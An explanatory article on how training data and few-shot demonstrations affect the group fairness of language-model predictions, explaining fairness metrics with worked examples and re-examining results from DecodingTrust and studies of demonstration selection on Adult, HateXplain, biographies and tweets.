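# How the choice of training data and prompt examples affects the fairness of language-model predictions

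## How examples shape a prediction and how group fairness is measured

A large language model is a neural network trained on a huge body of text to predict what comes next. People use these models to write and to classify. For example, a model can predict from a description of a person whether that person earns a high salary, or classify a post as offensive or not. Its answer depends partly on the examples in its training data and on any examples in the prompt, the text that a user sends to the model. Changing either set of examples can widen or narrow the gap between the model's results for women and for men, sometimes with little change in overall accuracy.

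The *sensitive attribute* is the characteristic that defines the groups, such as sex, race or age. *Group fairness* requires some statistic of the predictions to be equal, or nearly equal, across the groups. There are several such statistics, and the same predictions can look fair on one and badly unfair on another, so a claim that some choice of examples is "fairer" means little unless we know which statistic was used.

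### Examples in training and examples in the prompt

In training, an algorithm feeds an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the correct one, and adjusts each of the network's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the weights reflect all the examples and affect every later prediction for every user. Developers often add a smaller round of training, called fine-tuning, on labelled examples of a single task.

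Examples in the prompt leave the weights alone. A *demonstration*, also called a shot, is a worked example, input plus answer, that the user places in the prompt before the case to be predicted. *In-context learning* means making a model perform a task through instructions and demonstrations, without changing its weights. OpenAI's researchers set out the vocabulary in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), their paper on GPT-3. In *zero-shot* prompting the model gets only an instruction. In *few-shot* prompting it gets a handful of demonstrations too, though for GPT-3 the "handful" was typically 10 to 100, as many as would fit. Guo, Gao and colleagues, in *The Silent Amplifier*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference, write the prediction as

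ŷ = argmax over y in Y of p_M(y | C, x)

where M is the model, x the new case, Y the set of possible answers and C the demonstrations. The weights of M are the same whatever C contains. A different C gives different probabilities, and so perhaps a different answer, for this one request only.

Most research on prompts and fairness starts from the constraint that people who use a language model often can't change how it was trained. Aguirre, Sasse and colleagues (2023) point out in *Selecting Shots for Demographic Fairness in Few-Shot Learning with Large Language Models* that training data are often proprietary, training a model from scratch is expensive, and many leading models are closed. Someone who rents access to a model can still choose the demonstrations. They acknowledge that a method for choosing demonstrations needs a large pool of labelled examples, and that anyone with thousands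 of labelled examples could train a classifier on them instead. But they argue that experiments with a large pool can still show which few examples would be worth labelling.

Here is a short few-shot prompt with invented people. It follows, in simplified wording, a template from Hu, Liu and Du (2024), in *Strategic Demonstration Selection for Improved Fairness in LLM In-Context Learning*:

> Does this person earn more than $50,000 a year? Reply "greater than 50K" or "less than or equal to 50K".
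>
> Example 1: age 44, private employer, bachelor's degree, married, manager, male, 50 hours a week. Income: greater than 50K.
>
> Example 2: age 27, private employer, high-school diploma, never married, clerical work, female, 35 hours a week. Income: less than or equal to 50K.
>
> Now classify: age 39, local government, master's degree, divorced, teacher, female, 40 hours a week. Income:

Without the two examples, this would be a zero-shot prompt. The only man in the prompt is a high earner, and the only woman is not. Someone could replace both with high-earning women without changing the question. Experiments on demonstrations and fairness consist largely of such substitutions.

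The models in those experiments are mostly old. Aguirre and colleagues used models such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and Hu and colleagues added GPT-4-turbo and the Claude 3 family. Demonstrations usually made such models more accurate, but they often don't help later models. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports that for strong models, eight retrieved demonstrations with worked reasoning mostly did no better than none, and served mainly to set the format of the answer. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) reports that worked-reasoning demonstrations taken from the dataset significantly lowered the scores of models specialised in reasoning. In a classification test in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, at best 1) of 0.907 with no demonstrations, 0.635 with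 two, and about 0.78 with five or eight. These three papers concern performance, and a drop in performance may not affect every group equally. They do show that demonstrations still change the predictions of fairly recent models, sometimes by a lot, and that a gain over zero-shot prompting measured in 2023 may not hold for newer models.

### The Adult dataset

The people in the prompt above resemble rows of the Adult dataset. It has 48,842 rows, each apparently describing one person by 14 attributes, including age, sex and race. The task is to predict whether that person's income exceeds $50,000 a year. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues traced the rows to a 1994 survey by the US Census Bureau and found more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness that use them.

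They also found a problem with the $50,000 threshold. In 1994 the median US income was $26,000, and an income of $50,000 was at the 76th percentile for the whole population, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. Only about one woman in nine earned more than $50,000, so a model can be right about women most of the time by predicting that almost none of them did. A standard logistic regression was 85% accurate on the whole dataset, 91.4% on Black people and 92.7% on women, which reverses the usual pattern of models doing worse on disadvantaged groups.

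When Ding and colleagues rebuilt the data with actual incomes and varied the threshold from $6,000 to $70,000, the measured unfairness changed substantially, as did the accuracy lost by removing it. Equalising the groups reduced accuracy considerably more near $25,000 than near $50,000. Results on Adult therefore depend partly on its $50,000 cut-off. Ding and colleagues offered a replacement, ACSIncome, with about 1.66 million rows from 2018. Three years after they introduced it, Hu and colleagues still used Adult, keeping ten of its attributes and dropping others, including race.

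### Three criteria and a worked example

Let Y be the true label, Ŷ the prediction and A the sensitive attribute, with 1 as the positive label, here a high income. For each group g there are three rates to compare:

- the selection rate, SR(g) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = g)
- the true positive rate, or recall, TPR(g) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = g)
- the false positive rate, FPR(g) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = g)

*Demographic parity* means equal selection rates across groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed two alternatives in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. *Equalized odds* requires the prediction to be independent of the group given the true label. For yes-or-no predictions, this means that true positive rates and false positive rates are each equal across groups. *Equal opportunity* requires only equal true positive rates. Researchers report how far predictions depart from each criterion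 as a difference or a ratio. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a guide that comes with the widely used software package Fairlearn, gives both forms for demographic parity.

| Criterion | Difference (0 is fairest) | Ratio (1 is fairest) |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | highest SR − lowest SR | lowest SR / highest SR |
| Equalized odds | the larger of the TPR gap and the FPR gap | the smaller of the TPR ratio and the FPR ratio |
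| Equal opportunity | highest TPR − lowest TPR | lowest TPR / highest TPR |

According to Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, demographic parity is also called "statistical parity", "independence", "disparate impact" and "group fairness". Aguirre and colleagues report 1 minus the equal opportunity gap, so a higher number means fairer predictions.

Suppose a model classifies 100 men and 100 women. Of the men, 60 are truly high earners, against 30 of the women.

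| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 60 | 30 |
| Positives the model finds | 54 | 21 |
| False positives | 8 | 7 |
| Accuracy | (54 + 32) / 100 = 86% | (21 + 63) / 100 = 84% |
| Selection rate | 62 / 100 = 0.62 | 28 / 100 = 0.28 |
| True positive rate | 54 / 60 = 0.90 | 21 / 30 = 0.70 |
| False positive rate | 8 / 40 = 0.20 | 7 / 70 = 0.10 |

The gap in accuracy between men and women, one of the bias measures in Guo and colleagues' paper, is only 0.02. But the demographic parity difference is 0.62 − 0.28 = 0.34. The gap in true positive rates is 0.20 and the gap in false positive rates is 0.10, so the equalized odds difference, the larger of the two, is 0.20. Accuracy doesn't reflect these differences because it counts every mistake alike. The model makes 14 mistakes about men, 8 of which place them too high, and 16 about women, 9 of which place them too low.

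A perfect classifier would select exactly 60 men and 30 women from the same 200 people, giving a demographic parity difference of 0.30 and an equalized odds difference of 0. Nearly all of the imperfect model's demographic parity difference of 0.34 therefore reflects the gap in base rates, the shares of each group that are truly positive. Despite its name, *base rate parity* is a gap of this kind among the demonstrations in a prompt, so it describes the examples rather than the predictions.

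Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to demographic parity. It rules out the perfect predictor where base rates differ, and it permits a lender to accept qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other as long as the percentages match, which can easily happen when there is little training data on the second group. Someone who thinks women's lower incomes in 1994 were partly the product of discrimination may still prefer demographic parity, because equalized odds takes the labels as given and so allows a model to reproduce those incomes faithfully. Calculations on the predictions can't settle this disagreement. Hardt and colleagues call all such criteria "oblivious" because they depend only on predictions, true labels and group membership. Oblivious criteria can therefore be applied to a closed language model without looking inside it, but Hardt and colleagues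 also prove that no oblivious test can distinguish between certain situations that differ in how the data arose and in what seems intuitively fair.

Some experimenters avoid the base-rate problem by balancing the test set. Hu and colleagues drew 512 test cases with equal numbers of women and men, and half of each group earned over $50,000. On such a set, each group's selection rate is the average of its true and false positive rates, and a perfect classifier has a demographic parity difference of 0. In one of their runs with GPT-3.5-turbo, the true positive rate was 0.125 higher for men than for women and the false positive rate was 0.164 higher, so the demographic parity difference was the average of the two, 0.1445. The drawback is that the results describe a population in which half of all women earn over $50,000, which is very different from the population the data came from.

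A ratio can suggest a large disparity even when the difference is small. If a model selects 2% of men and 1% of women, the difference is only 0.01, but the ratio is 0.5. Hardt and colleagues mention a legal rule of thumb, the "80% rule", under which one group's selection rate should be at least 0.8 of the other's. The model in the table has a ratio of 0.28 / 0.62 = 0.45 and fails, but so does the perfect classifier, at 0.50. Ratios can also mislead when rates are near zero. In another run by Hu and colleagues, the model wrongly classed 9.4% of low-earning men and none of the low-earning women as high earners. The equalized odds ratio was therefore 0, the worst possible value, though the difference was a less extreme 0.23. Their formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Applied literally to a perfect classifier, which has no false positives in either group,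 it also gives a ratio of 0.

### Small groups

Every one of these rates is an estimate from a test set, and often only a small part of the test set counts. In the worked example the women's true positive rate rests on 30 people, each worth 3.3 percentage points. Had the model found 24 of them instead of 21, the gap of 0.20 would have been 0.10. The standard error of a difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, estimated from n₁ and n₂ people, is

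SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

The standard error of the gap in true positive rates is about 0.09, so the usual 95% interval for the gap runs from roughly 0.02 to 0.38. The demographic parity difference is steadier, at 0.34 plus or minus 0.13, because it uses all 200 people. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) describes the same contrast in practice. In its experiments on predicting people's occupations, models trained on small samples had gender gaps in true positive rate that occasionally had the opposite sign from the rest. It recommends the demographic parity gap for small datasets, which makes statistical sense, but a perfect classifier can fail that criterion.

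In *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020) simulated two groups with true positive rates of 95% and 90%. The smaller group made up 20% of the data, and 20% of each group was positive. They needed at least 96,000 labelled cases for a 95% chance of estimating the 0.05 gap to within 0.01, because only 4% of the cases (20% of 20%) were positive cases from the smaller group, which are the only ones that can be used to estimate its true positive rate. When they drew 50, 100 or 200 labelled cases from real fairness datasets, the estimated gap was often two or three times the true one, and a fair number of the estimates had the wrong sign.

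The estimated gaps are noisy and also too high on average. If two groups have 30 truly positive test cases each and a model's true recall is 0.80 in both, the measured recalls will usually still differ by chance. Because researchers report the size of the gap and ignore its sign, these errors don't cancel, and the measured gap averages about 0.08 even though the true gap is zero. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, prove that several common summaries of group gaps are too high on average. For the variance of a rate across groups, the excess equals the average sampling variance of the groups' estimates, so it is largest when groups are small. Crossing two sensitive attributes can produce very small groups. In Adult, some combinations of race and gender have fewer than 50 people, and many combinations of race and ten-year age band have only one. When Lum and colleagues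 corrected for the excess on Adult, differences between groups that had looked statistically significant no longer were.

The remedy is to report uncertainty and to accept that there may be no answer for very small groups. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, replace the fixed threshold with a significance test of whether a gap in selection rates could be sampling noise. They use a standard large-sample test when every relevant count is at least 30 and a Bayesian calculation otherwise. Their method also gives the smallest group size at which a disadvantage can be detected. If a model rejects half the population, a group of ten shows a significant disadvantage only when at least nine of its members are rejected. If the model rejects 90% of the population, a group needs at least 35 members to show a significant disadvantage, even when all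 of them are rejected. In a case study of juvenile reoffending, *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) found that the uncertainty was often too great to call a model fair or unfair. It concludes that having enough people from each group in the test set is at least as important as having them in the training set.

Hu and colleagues used 512 balanced test cases, so each true positive rate is based on about 128 people, and a gap of 0.125 has a margin of error of about 0.11 either way. That gap also comes from a single random draw of demonstrations. When they compared strategies for choosing demonstrations on Adult, they used five draws with GPT-3.5-turbo and reported standard errors, but those errors reflect only the variation between draws of demonstrations, not the variation from sampling the test set. Comparing two prompts on the same test cases is somewhat safer than relying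 on either gap alone, because chance differences in who was sampled affect both prompts. Even then, a difference of one or two percentage points between prompts is weak evidence that one is fairer.

### Equally bad for everyone

A gap measures only the difference between groups, so a useless model can have a gap of 0. Hardt and colleagues note that a predictor that gives everyone the same answer trivially satisfies equalized odds. In the worked example, a model that labels all 200 people low earners has a true positive rate of 0 and a false positive rate of 0 for both sexes, so all its differences are 0.

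Language models can score well on fairness while classifying poorly. Aguirre and colleagues gave Google's UL2 ten demonstrations, picked for their diversity, and tested it on detecting offensive language in HateXplain, a set of social-media posts. The model got a perfect fairness score of 100 but an F1 of only 44.4 out of 100, probably because it gave nearly every post the same label. The researchers found that the fairest models often performed worse than random guessing, and they disregarded the fairness scores of any that did.

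A model's fairness scores can also improve because it gets worse for one group. Suppose someone adjusts the model in the worked example so that it finds only 42 of the 60 high-earning men, with 4 false positives. Men's true and false positive rates drop to 0.70 and 0.10, the same as the women's. The equalized odds difference falls from 0.20 to 0 and the demographic parity difference from 0.34 to 0.18, but the model finds no more high-earning women than before, and its accuracy for men falls from 86% to 78%. If a positive label meant getting a loan, twelve more creditworthy men would be denied one.

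Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this "levelling down" and argue that it is a common result of enforcing group fairness by formula. They object to losses for the better-off group that help nobody, but accept that when the number of loans is fixed, giving more to one group means giving fewer to another. As an alternative to equal recall, they propose minimum rates, such as recall of at least 0.80 in every group. In this example, the model would have to correctly identify three more women, with no change to its results for men. Readers can therefore tell whether a smaller gap is an improvement only if an experiment reports the rates for each group, since the gap alone doesn't show which rates changed.

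### Two other things called fairness

Some papers on choosing examples use "fairness" to mean something other than the treatment of social groups, so their results are easy to misapply.

One usage concerns answer labels. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-guided Few-shot Prompting for Large Language Models*, start from the fact that a prompt can tilt a model towards one answer before there is any real question. To measure the tilt they put a meaningless input such as "[N/A]" after the demonstrations and record the probability of each label. The fairness of a prompt ρ is the entropy of those probabilities,

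fair(ρ) = −Σ p(y | ρ, [N/A]) · log p(y | ρ, [N/A])

summed over the labels y. With two labels and natural logarithms, an even split scores 0.69, the maximum, and a 90–10 split scores 0.33. Ma and colleagues found that prompts with higher scores tended to be more accurate, and they build prompts greedily, adding at each step the demonstration that raises the score most. In a footnote they distinguish this from social bias, and the two really can come apart. A prompt could split evenly on "[N/A]" and still lead the model to call men high earners and women low earners. Conversely, a model that answers "low income" to everything has the worst possible entropy and a demographic parity difference of 0.

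The other usage concerns credit. *Data valuation* gives each training example a number for its contribution to a model's quality. In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) wanted these numbers to be equitable, partly so that people could be paid for their data. An example that never changes the model's performance, whatever other examples it joins, should get zero. Two examples that always make the same difference should get the same value. If the measure of performance is a sum of separate scores, an example's value should be the sum of its values for each score. The Shapley value, from game theory, is the only formula that meets these conditions, up to a constant factor. Fairness here means fairness to the data points, or to whoever supplied them. If the measure of performance is accuracy, these conditions therefore treat a high value as fair for an example that raises accuracy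 by strengthening a stereotype.

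## Skewed and balanced prompts given to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a broad evaluation of the March 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, included an early controlled test of how demonstrations affect fairness. The researchers turned rows of the Adult dataset into text and asked the models whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. One row describes a 19-year-old white woman who has never married and works 24 hours a week in a service job. Each test set had 200 people. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0 so that the same prompt would give the same or nearly the same answer every time.

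The experiments varied how strongly high income correlated with being male, sometimes among the people in the test set and sometimes among the demonstrations in the prompt.

### Base rate parity

Wang and colleagues measure this skew by *base rate parity*,

b = P(Y = 1 | A = 1) − P(Y = 1 | A = 0)

where Y = 1 means a high income, A = 1 a man and A = 0 a woman. It is the share of men in a set of examples who are high earners, minus the same share for women. At 0, high incomes are equally common among men and women. At 1, every man is a high earner and no woman is.

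Here is one way to make up a prompt of 32 demonstrations at each of the three levels in the experiment, assuming 16 men, 16 women and 16 high earners in total:

| Base rate parity | Men, high income | Men, low income | Women, high income | Women, low income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 1 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

Other mixtures also have a parity of 0. For example, if only 4 of the 16 men and 4 of the 16 women had high incomes, the prompt would contain 8 high earners instead of 16, which might lead a model to predict low incomes more often. At a parity of 1, only the numbers of men and women can vary, and sex predicts income perfectly within the prompt.

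### Predictions without demonstrations

The researchers began with zero-shot prompts and three test sets of differing parity.

| Model | Parity of test set | Accuracy | Demographic parity difference | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 63.5% | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.5 | 68.5% | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 73.0% | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 72.5% | 0.21 | 0.26 |
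| GPT-4 | 0.5 | 78.5% | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 85.5% | 0.71 | 0.95 |

Wang and colleagues treat the growing gaps as a sign of bias in the models. Because GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 and also had larger gaps, they infer a trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

Much of this is arithmetic. A perfect classifier would have a demographic parity difference of 0.5 on the test set with parity 0.5, so GPT-4's 0.47 there is about what correct predictions would produce. At a parity of 1, accuracy and the demographic parity difference carry the same information. All the men are high earners and all the women are low earners, so if there are equally many of each, and the model selects men more often, then

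accuracy = (1 + demographic parity difference) / 2

The published figures fit exactly: (1 + 0.46) / 2 = 0.73 for GPT-3.5 and (1 + 0.71) / 2 = 0.855 for GPT-4. On that test set, a model can't become more accurate without a larger gap, whatever it predicts about women's incomes in general. The set contains no high-earning women and no low-earning men, so the equalized odds difference is undefined. GPT-4's reported value of 0.95 may be its recall for men, with the missing rate for women counted as 0.

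The results at a parity of 0 are more informative about the models, since a perfect classifier would have no gap there. GPT-3.5's selection rates for men and women differed by 0.17, and GPT-4's by 0.21. On test sets balanced by race, the gaps between white and Black people were 0.14 for GPT-3.5 and 0.16 for GPT-4. The gaps between people of above-average and below-average age were 0.09 and 0.14. GPT-4 had the larger gap each time, but with 200 people, differences this small between two models could easily be due to chance.

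### Skewed demonstrations and a balanced test set

In the central experiment, Wang and colleagues put 32 demonstrations in the prompt, the most that would fit, and varied the demonstrations' parity while keeping the test set's parity at 0.

The balanced test set avoids the problem with the zero-shot results. If high incomes were more common among the men in the test set, a larger gap in predictions might only mean that the model had become more accurate. Equal base rates rule out that explanation. The model, the question and the test set's balance also stay the same across prompts, so if the gap grows as the demonstrations become more skewed, the prompt is the cause.

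This argument applies to changes in the gap, not to its size under any one prompt. The zero-shot gaps of 0.17 and 0.21 appeared without any demonstrations. They may come from the models' training or from other differences between the men and women in the test set, who have the same mix of incomes but may differ in working hours or marital status.

The table repeats the zero-shot results at a parity of 0 for comparison.

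| Model | Demonstrations | Accuracy | Demographic parity difference | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | none | 63.5% | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 32, parity 0 | 61.5% | 0.033 | 0.057 |
| GPT-3.5 | 32, parity 0.5 | 69.5% | 0.026 | 0.062 |
| GPT-3.5 | 32, parity 1 | 70.5% | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4 | none | 72.5% | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 | 32, parity 0 | 72.0% | 0.10 | 0.12 |
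| GPT-4 | 32, parity 0.5 | 78.5% | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 32, parity 1 | 79.0% | 0.28 | 0.34 |

Going from balanced to fully skewed demonstrations roughly tripled both gaps for both models. Wang and colleagues conclude that a more imbalanced prompt makes predictions less fair.

However, nearly all of the increase came between 0.5 and 1. At 0.5 the gaps were about the same as with balanced demonstrations, and one was slightly smaller. The clear effect therefore comes from a prompt in which every man is a high earner and no woman is. A random draw of 32 people from Adult would almost never look like that, because most people of both sexes in the dataset earn less than $50,000. But the threshold may not be general. *DemoShapley* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reused the design on GPT-3.5 to test methods of choosing demonstrations, and with 16 demonstrations the demographic parity difference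 was already larger at 0.5 than at 0 for every method.

Even the fully skewed prompt changed only some of the answers. GPT-4 had a demographic parity difference of 0.28 and an accuracy of 79%. A model that copied the pattern in the demonstrations would label every man a high earner and every woman a low earner, giving a difference of 1 and, with equal numbers of men and women, an accuracy of 50%.

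For GPT-3.5, skewed demonstrations led to less fair predictions than balanced ones, but there is no sign that they were worse than zero-shot prompting. Its demographic parity difference was 0.12 with fully skewed demonstrations and 0.17 with none, and its equalized odds difference was the same in both cases. GPT-4, however, had larger gaps with fully skewed demonstrations than with none.

Accuracy also rose between the balanced and the fully skewed prompt, by 9 points for GPT-3.5 and 7 for GPT-4. Simply favouring men wouldn't have helped, because sex alone gives no information about income in this test set. But the prompts contained different people, and perhaps different overall shares of high earners, and either could change how often a model predicts a high income. It is therefore safe to attribute the growth in the gap to the prompt, but the skew between men and women may not explain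 all of it, since something else about the 32 people could have contributed.

*BiasICL* (2025), a later paper on models that take images as well as text, separates these influences. It varies the share of positive labels in the whole prompt and, separately, the share within each demographic group. To study the number of demonstrations, it adds examples while keeping each group's share of positive labels equal to the share in the test set.

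Repeating the test with different demonstrations would also help, because another 32 people with the same parity might give a different result. Wang and colleagues list five repetitions of each test in their table of costs, but they report no spread, and every published accuracy corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 200, as a single run would give. With about 100 men and 100 women, a demographic parity difference has a margin of error of up to 0.14 either way, though comparisons between prompts on the same people are more precise. GPT-4's increase of 0.18 is therefore reasonably good evidence of an effect, and GPT-3.5's increase of 0.09 is weaker evidence.

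### Adding balanced demonstrations

Wang and colleagues also tested whether balanced demonstrations could narrow a gap that skewed ones can widen. They gave the models 0, 16 or 32 demonstrations with a parity of 0, this time using a skewed test set with a stated parity of 0.5.

Their published results show a dramatic improvement. GPT-4's equalized odds difference falls from 0.95 with no demonstrations to 0.27 with 16 and 0.13 with 32. But the starting point is probably wrong. The zero-shot figures in this comparison are identical, for both models and on all three measures, to the earlier zero-shot figures for a test set with a parity of 1. The figures for 16 and 32 demonstrations don't fit the formula that links accuracy to the gap on that set, so they seem to come from a different one. Using the earlier zero-shot results for a parity of 0.5 gives a more plausible comparison:

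| Model | Balanced demonstrations | Accuracy | Demographic parity difference | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 68.5% | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 67.5% | 0.25 | 0.084 |
| GPT-3.5 | 32 | 63.5% | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 78.5% | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4 | 16 | 78.0% | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4 | 32 | 75.0% | 0.30 | 0.13 |

With the substituted starting point, the improvement is smaller but still substantial, and accuracy falls less. With the published starting point, 32 demonstrations appear to reduce accuracy by about 10 points in each model. With the substituted one, they reduce it by 5 points for GPT-3.5 and 3.5 points for GPT-4, and 16 demonstrations reduce it by a point or less.

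The equalized odds difference is a better measure of fairness here than the demographic parity difference, because correct predictions would give a demographic parity difference of 0.5. GPT-4's fell from 0.47 to 0.30, which took it further from that value. Some loss of accuracy is unsurprising, since sex helps to predict income when the test set is skewed, and a model that relies on it less gets fewer answers right.

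Wang and colleagues conclude that as few as 16 balanced demonstrations can make the predictions fairer. Their results support this in comparison with zero-shot prompting, but part of the improvement could come from having demonstrations at all, rather than from their balance. They didn't try skewed demonstrations on this test set, and in the previous experiment GPT-3.5's demographic parity difference was smaller with any of the three sets of demonstrations than with none. They also don't report true and false positive rates for each sex, so readers can't tell whether the models found more of the high-earning women or fewer of the high-earning men.

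### Other models, then and since

Wang and colleagues also tested six open models from 2023, each with about 7 billion weights. They calculated a fairness score for each model by subtracting its average demographic parity difference from 1 and multiplying by 100. Four of the six, including Meta's Llama 2, scored 100, while GPT-3.5 scored about 78 and GPT-4 about 64. The four models probably scored 100 because they gave nearly everyone the same answer, since that score requires equal selection rates even on the test sets where high incomes were far more common among the men. The researchers partly credit Llama 2's result to its developers' work on fairness, which seems less likely. They acknowledge that a higher score goes with a weaker ability to predict.

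The experiment uses one dataset with artificial skews, and OpenAI has since replaced both of the main models. OpenAI hasn't published the models' training data, which, as the researchers note, makes it hard to explain why the models fail where they do. It also means that nobody outside the company can rule out that the training data included Adult, a public dataset.

No published study appears to have repeated the skewed-prompt test on a leading model from 2025 or 2026. The nearest work uses small models. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) tests GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with prompts that control the mix of groups and labels among the demonstrations. With no demonstrations, the model was 76.8% accurate on Adult and had a demographic parity difference of 0.26 between the sexes. A conventional classifier with no fairness correction was more accurate, at 84.9%, and had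 a smaller difference, at 0.18. A model released after 2023 can therefore also show a sizeable gap between men and women without any demonstrations.

Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026), in *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, used a balanced test set much like the one in the 2023 experiment, with 1,000 people from Adult divided equally by race and income. They tested three of Google's Gemma models, which have 1 or 2 billion weights, using prompts with 0, 4 or 8 demonstrations. They drew the demonstrations either at random or in equal numbers from each combination of race and income, and didn't try deliberately skewed prompts. Adding demonstrations made the models more accurate but introduced gaps between Black and white people, whereas balanced demonstrations had reduced the gap between the sexes in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The results depended so much on the prompting strategy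 that Tenorio and colleagues consider such tests a poor way to measure the bias of the model itself.

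## Six prompting strategies tested on hate speech, biographies and tweets

*DecodingTrust* used deliberately skewed prompts and data from a census survey. Aguirre and colleagues tested more ordinary ways of choosing demonstrations, on text written by people. They gave 12 models three classification tasks under six prompting settings, for 216 results. The paper was published in November 2024, but its first version appeared in 2023, and the models date from that year or earlier: OpenAI's davinci-003 and GPT-3.5-turbo, Google's UL2 and Flan-UL2, and eight models from the LLaMA and Llama 2 families, with 7 to 70 billion weights. Some of these were trained only to predict text, while others were also trained to follow instructions.

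| Dataset | Question | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | Does this post contain offensive language? | The race of the people the post targets |
| Bias in Bios | Which of eight occupations does this person have? | Women and men |
| Twitter Sentiment | Is this post happy or sad? | Tweets in African-American English and in Standard American English |

The biographies are grouped by the sex of the person described, and the HateXplain posts by the race of the people attacked, regardless of who wrote the post. The tweets are grouped by dialect, which serves as a proxy for the author's race.

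Aguirre and colleagues built balanced test sets of 8,000 examples each for the biography and tweet datasets. The biography set has 500 women and 500 men from each occupation, and the tweet set has 2,000 tweets for each combination of dialect and sentiment. The demonstration pools contained 183,638 biographies and 160,000 tweets.

### How each setting picks its examples

One setting is zero-shot. The other five put ten demonstrations in the prompt. (The researchers dropped a five-demonstration version after finding no meaningful difference.)

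- **Random:** ten examples drawn at random from the pool.
- **Similar:** the ten examples closest in meaning to the test case. A small language model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the method picks the closest lists.
- **Diverse:** one fixed set for all test cases. An algorithm sorts the pool into ten clusters by meaning and takes the example nearest the centre of each.
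- **Same group:** ten random examples from the test case's own group. A woman's biography comes with ten other women's biographies.
- **Representative:** one fixed set that covers the groups, such as five random women and five random men.

None of these settings controls which answers go with which group. A representative prompt could contain five female teachers and five male dentists, the kind of skew that widened the gaps in *DecodingTrust*.

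Performance is the F1 score, calculated separately for each answer and then averaged, on a scale of 0 to 100. Fairness is 100 minus the equal opportunity gap, so a higher score is fairer. When there are more than two groups, the researchers use the widest gap between any two. This tends to lower the fairness scores on HateXplain because it has several racial groups.

Their formula doesn't show how to combine eight occupations into one gap. But every fairness score for the biographies is a multiple of 0.2, and one person in 500 is 0.2%, so each score seems to come from a single occupation, presumably the one with the widest gap. If recall is around 80%, the gap in recall between 500 women and 500 men has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

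### The published averages

Each cell gives F1 and then fairness, averaged over all 12 models. The last column is the mean of the other three.

| Demonstrations | HateXplain | Biographies | Tweets | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 / 86.6 | 38.8 / 94.8 | 39.6 / 96.6 | 41.4 / 92.7 |
| Random | 49.6 / 78.9 | 66.0 / 88.2 | 42.9 / 97.1 | 52.8 / 88.1 |
| Similar | 52.1 / 77.5 | 62.3 / 90.8 | 50.9 / 97.7 | 55.1 / 88.7 |
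| Diverse | 46.3 / 77.3 | 66.1 / 88.4 | 43.9 / 96.7 | 52.1 / 87.5 |
| Same group | 49.2 / 80.0 | 65.8 / 89.2 | 43.2 / 94.6 | 52.7 / 87.9 |
| Representative | 50.6 / 82.2 | 64.4 / 89.6 | 43.0 / 96.8 | 52.7 / 89.5 |

Aguirre and colleagues report that random demonstrations improved performance about 70% of the time and reduced fairness about 60% of the time. Their full results contain 36 comparisons, one for each model on each dataset. F1 rose in 23 (64%) and fairness fell in 23 (64%). On HateXplain, average F1 rose from 45.8 to 49.6 while fairness fell from 86.6 to 78.9.

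### Models that perform below chance

The averages are misleading because they include all 12 models in every setting, even where a model couldn't do the task, though the researchers set such results aside when they discuss individual models. About a third of the results (74 of 216) are below chance.

With no demonstrations, Llama 2 13B had an F1 of 2.1 on the biographies and a perfect fairness score of 100. The researchers let each model write up to five tokens (short pieces of text) and looked for one of the permitted answers. A model that writes something else gets nearly every case wrong for both sexes, so it shows no gap between them. UL2's F1 of 44.4 on HateXplain is exactly what a model would score by giving every post the same answer, if that answer were right for 80% of them.

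The paper gives two different chance scores for each of two datasets. For the biographies, it gives 45.2 and 12.5. With eight equally common occupations, 12.5 is correct. For HateXplain, it gives 45.2 and 61.3. If 80% of the posts are offensive, random guessing would give an average F1 of about 45, and about 61 on the offensive posts alone, so 45.2 is the right comparison. The count of 74 uses chance scores of 12.5 for the biographies, 45.2 for HateXplain and 50 for the tweets.

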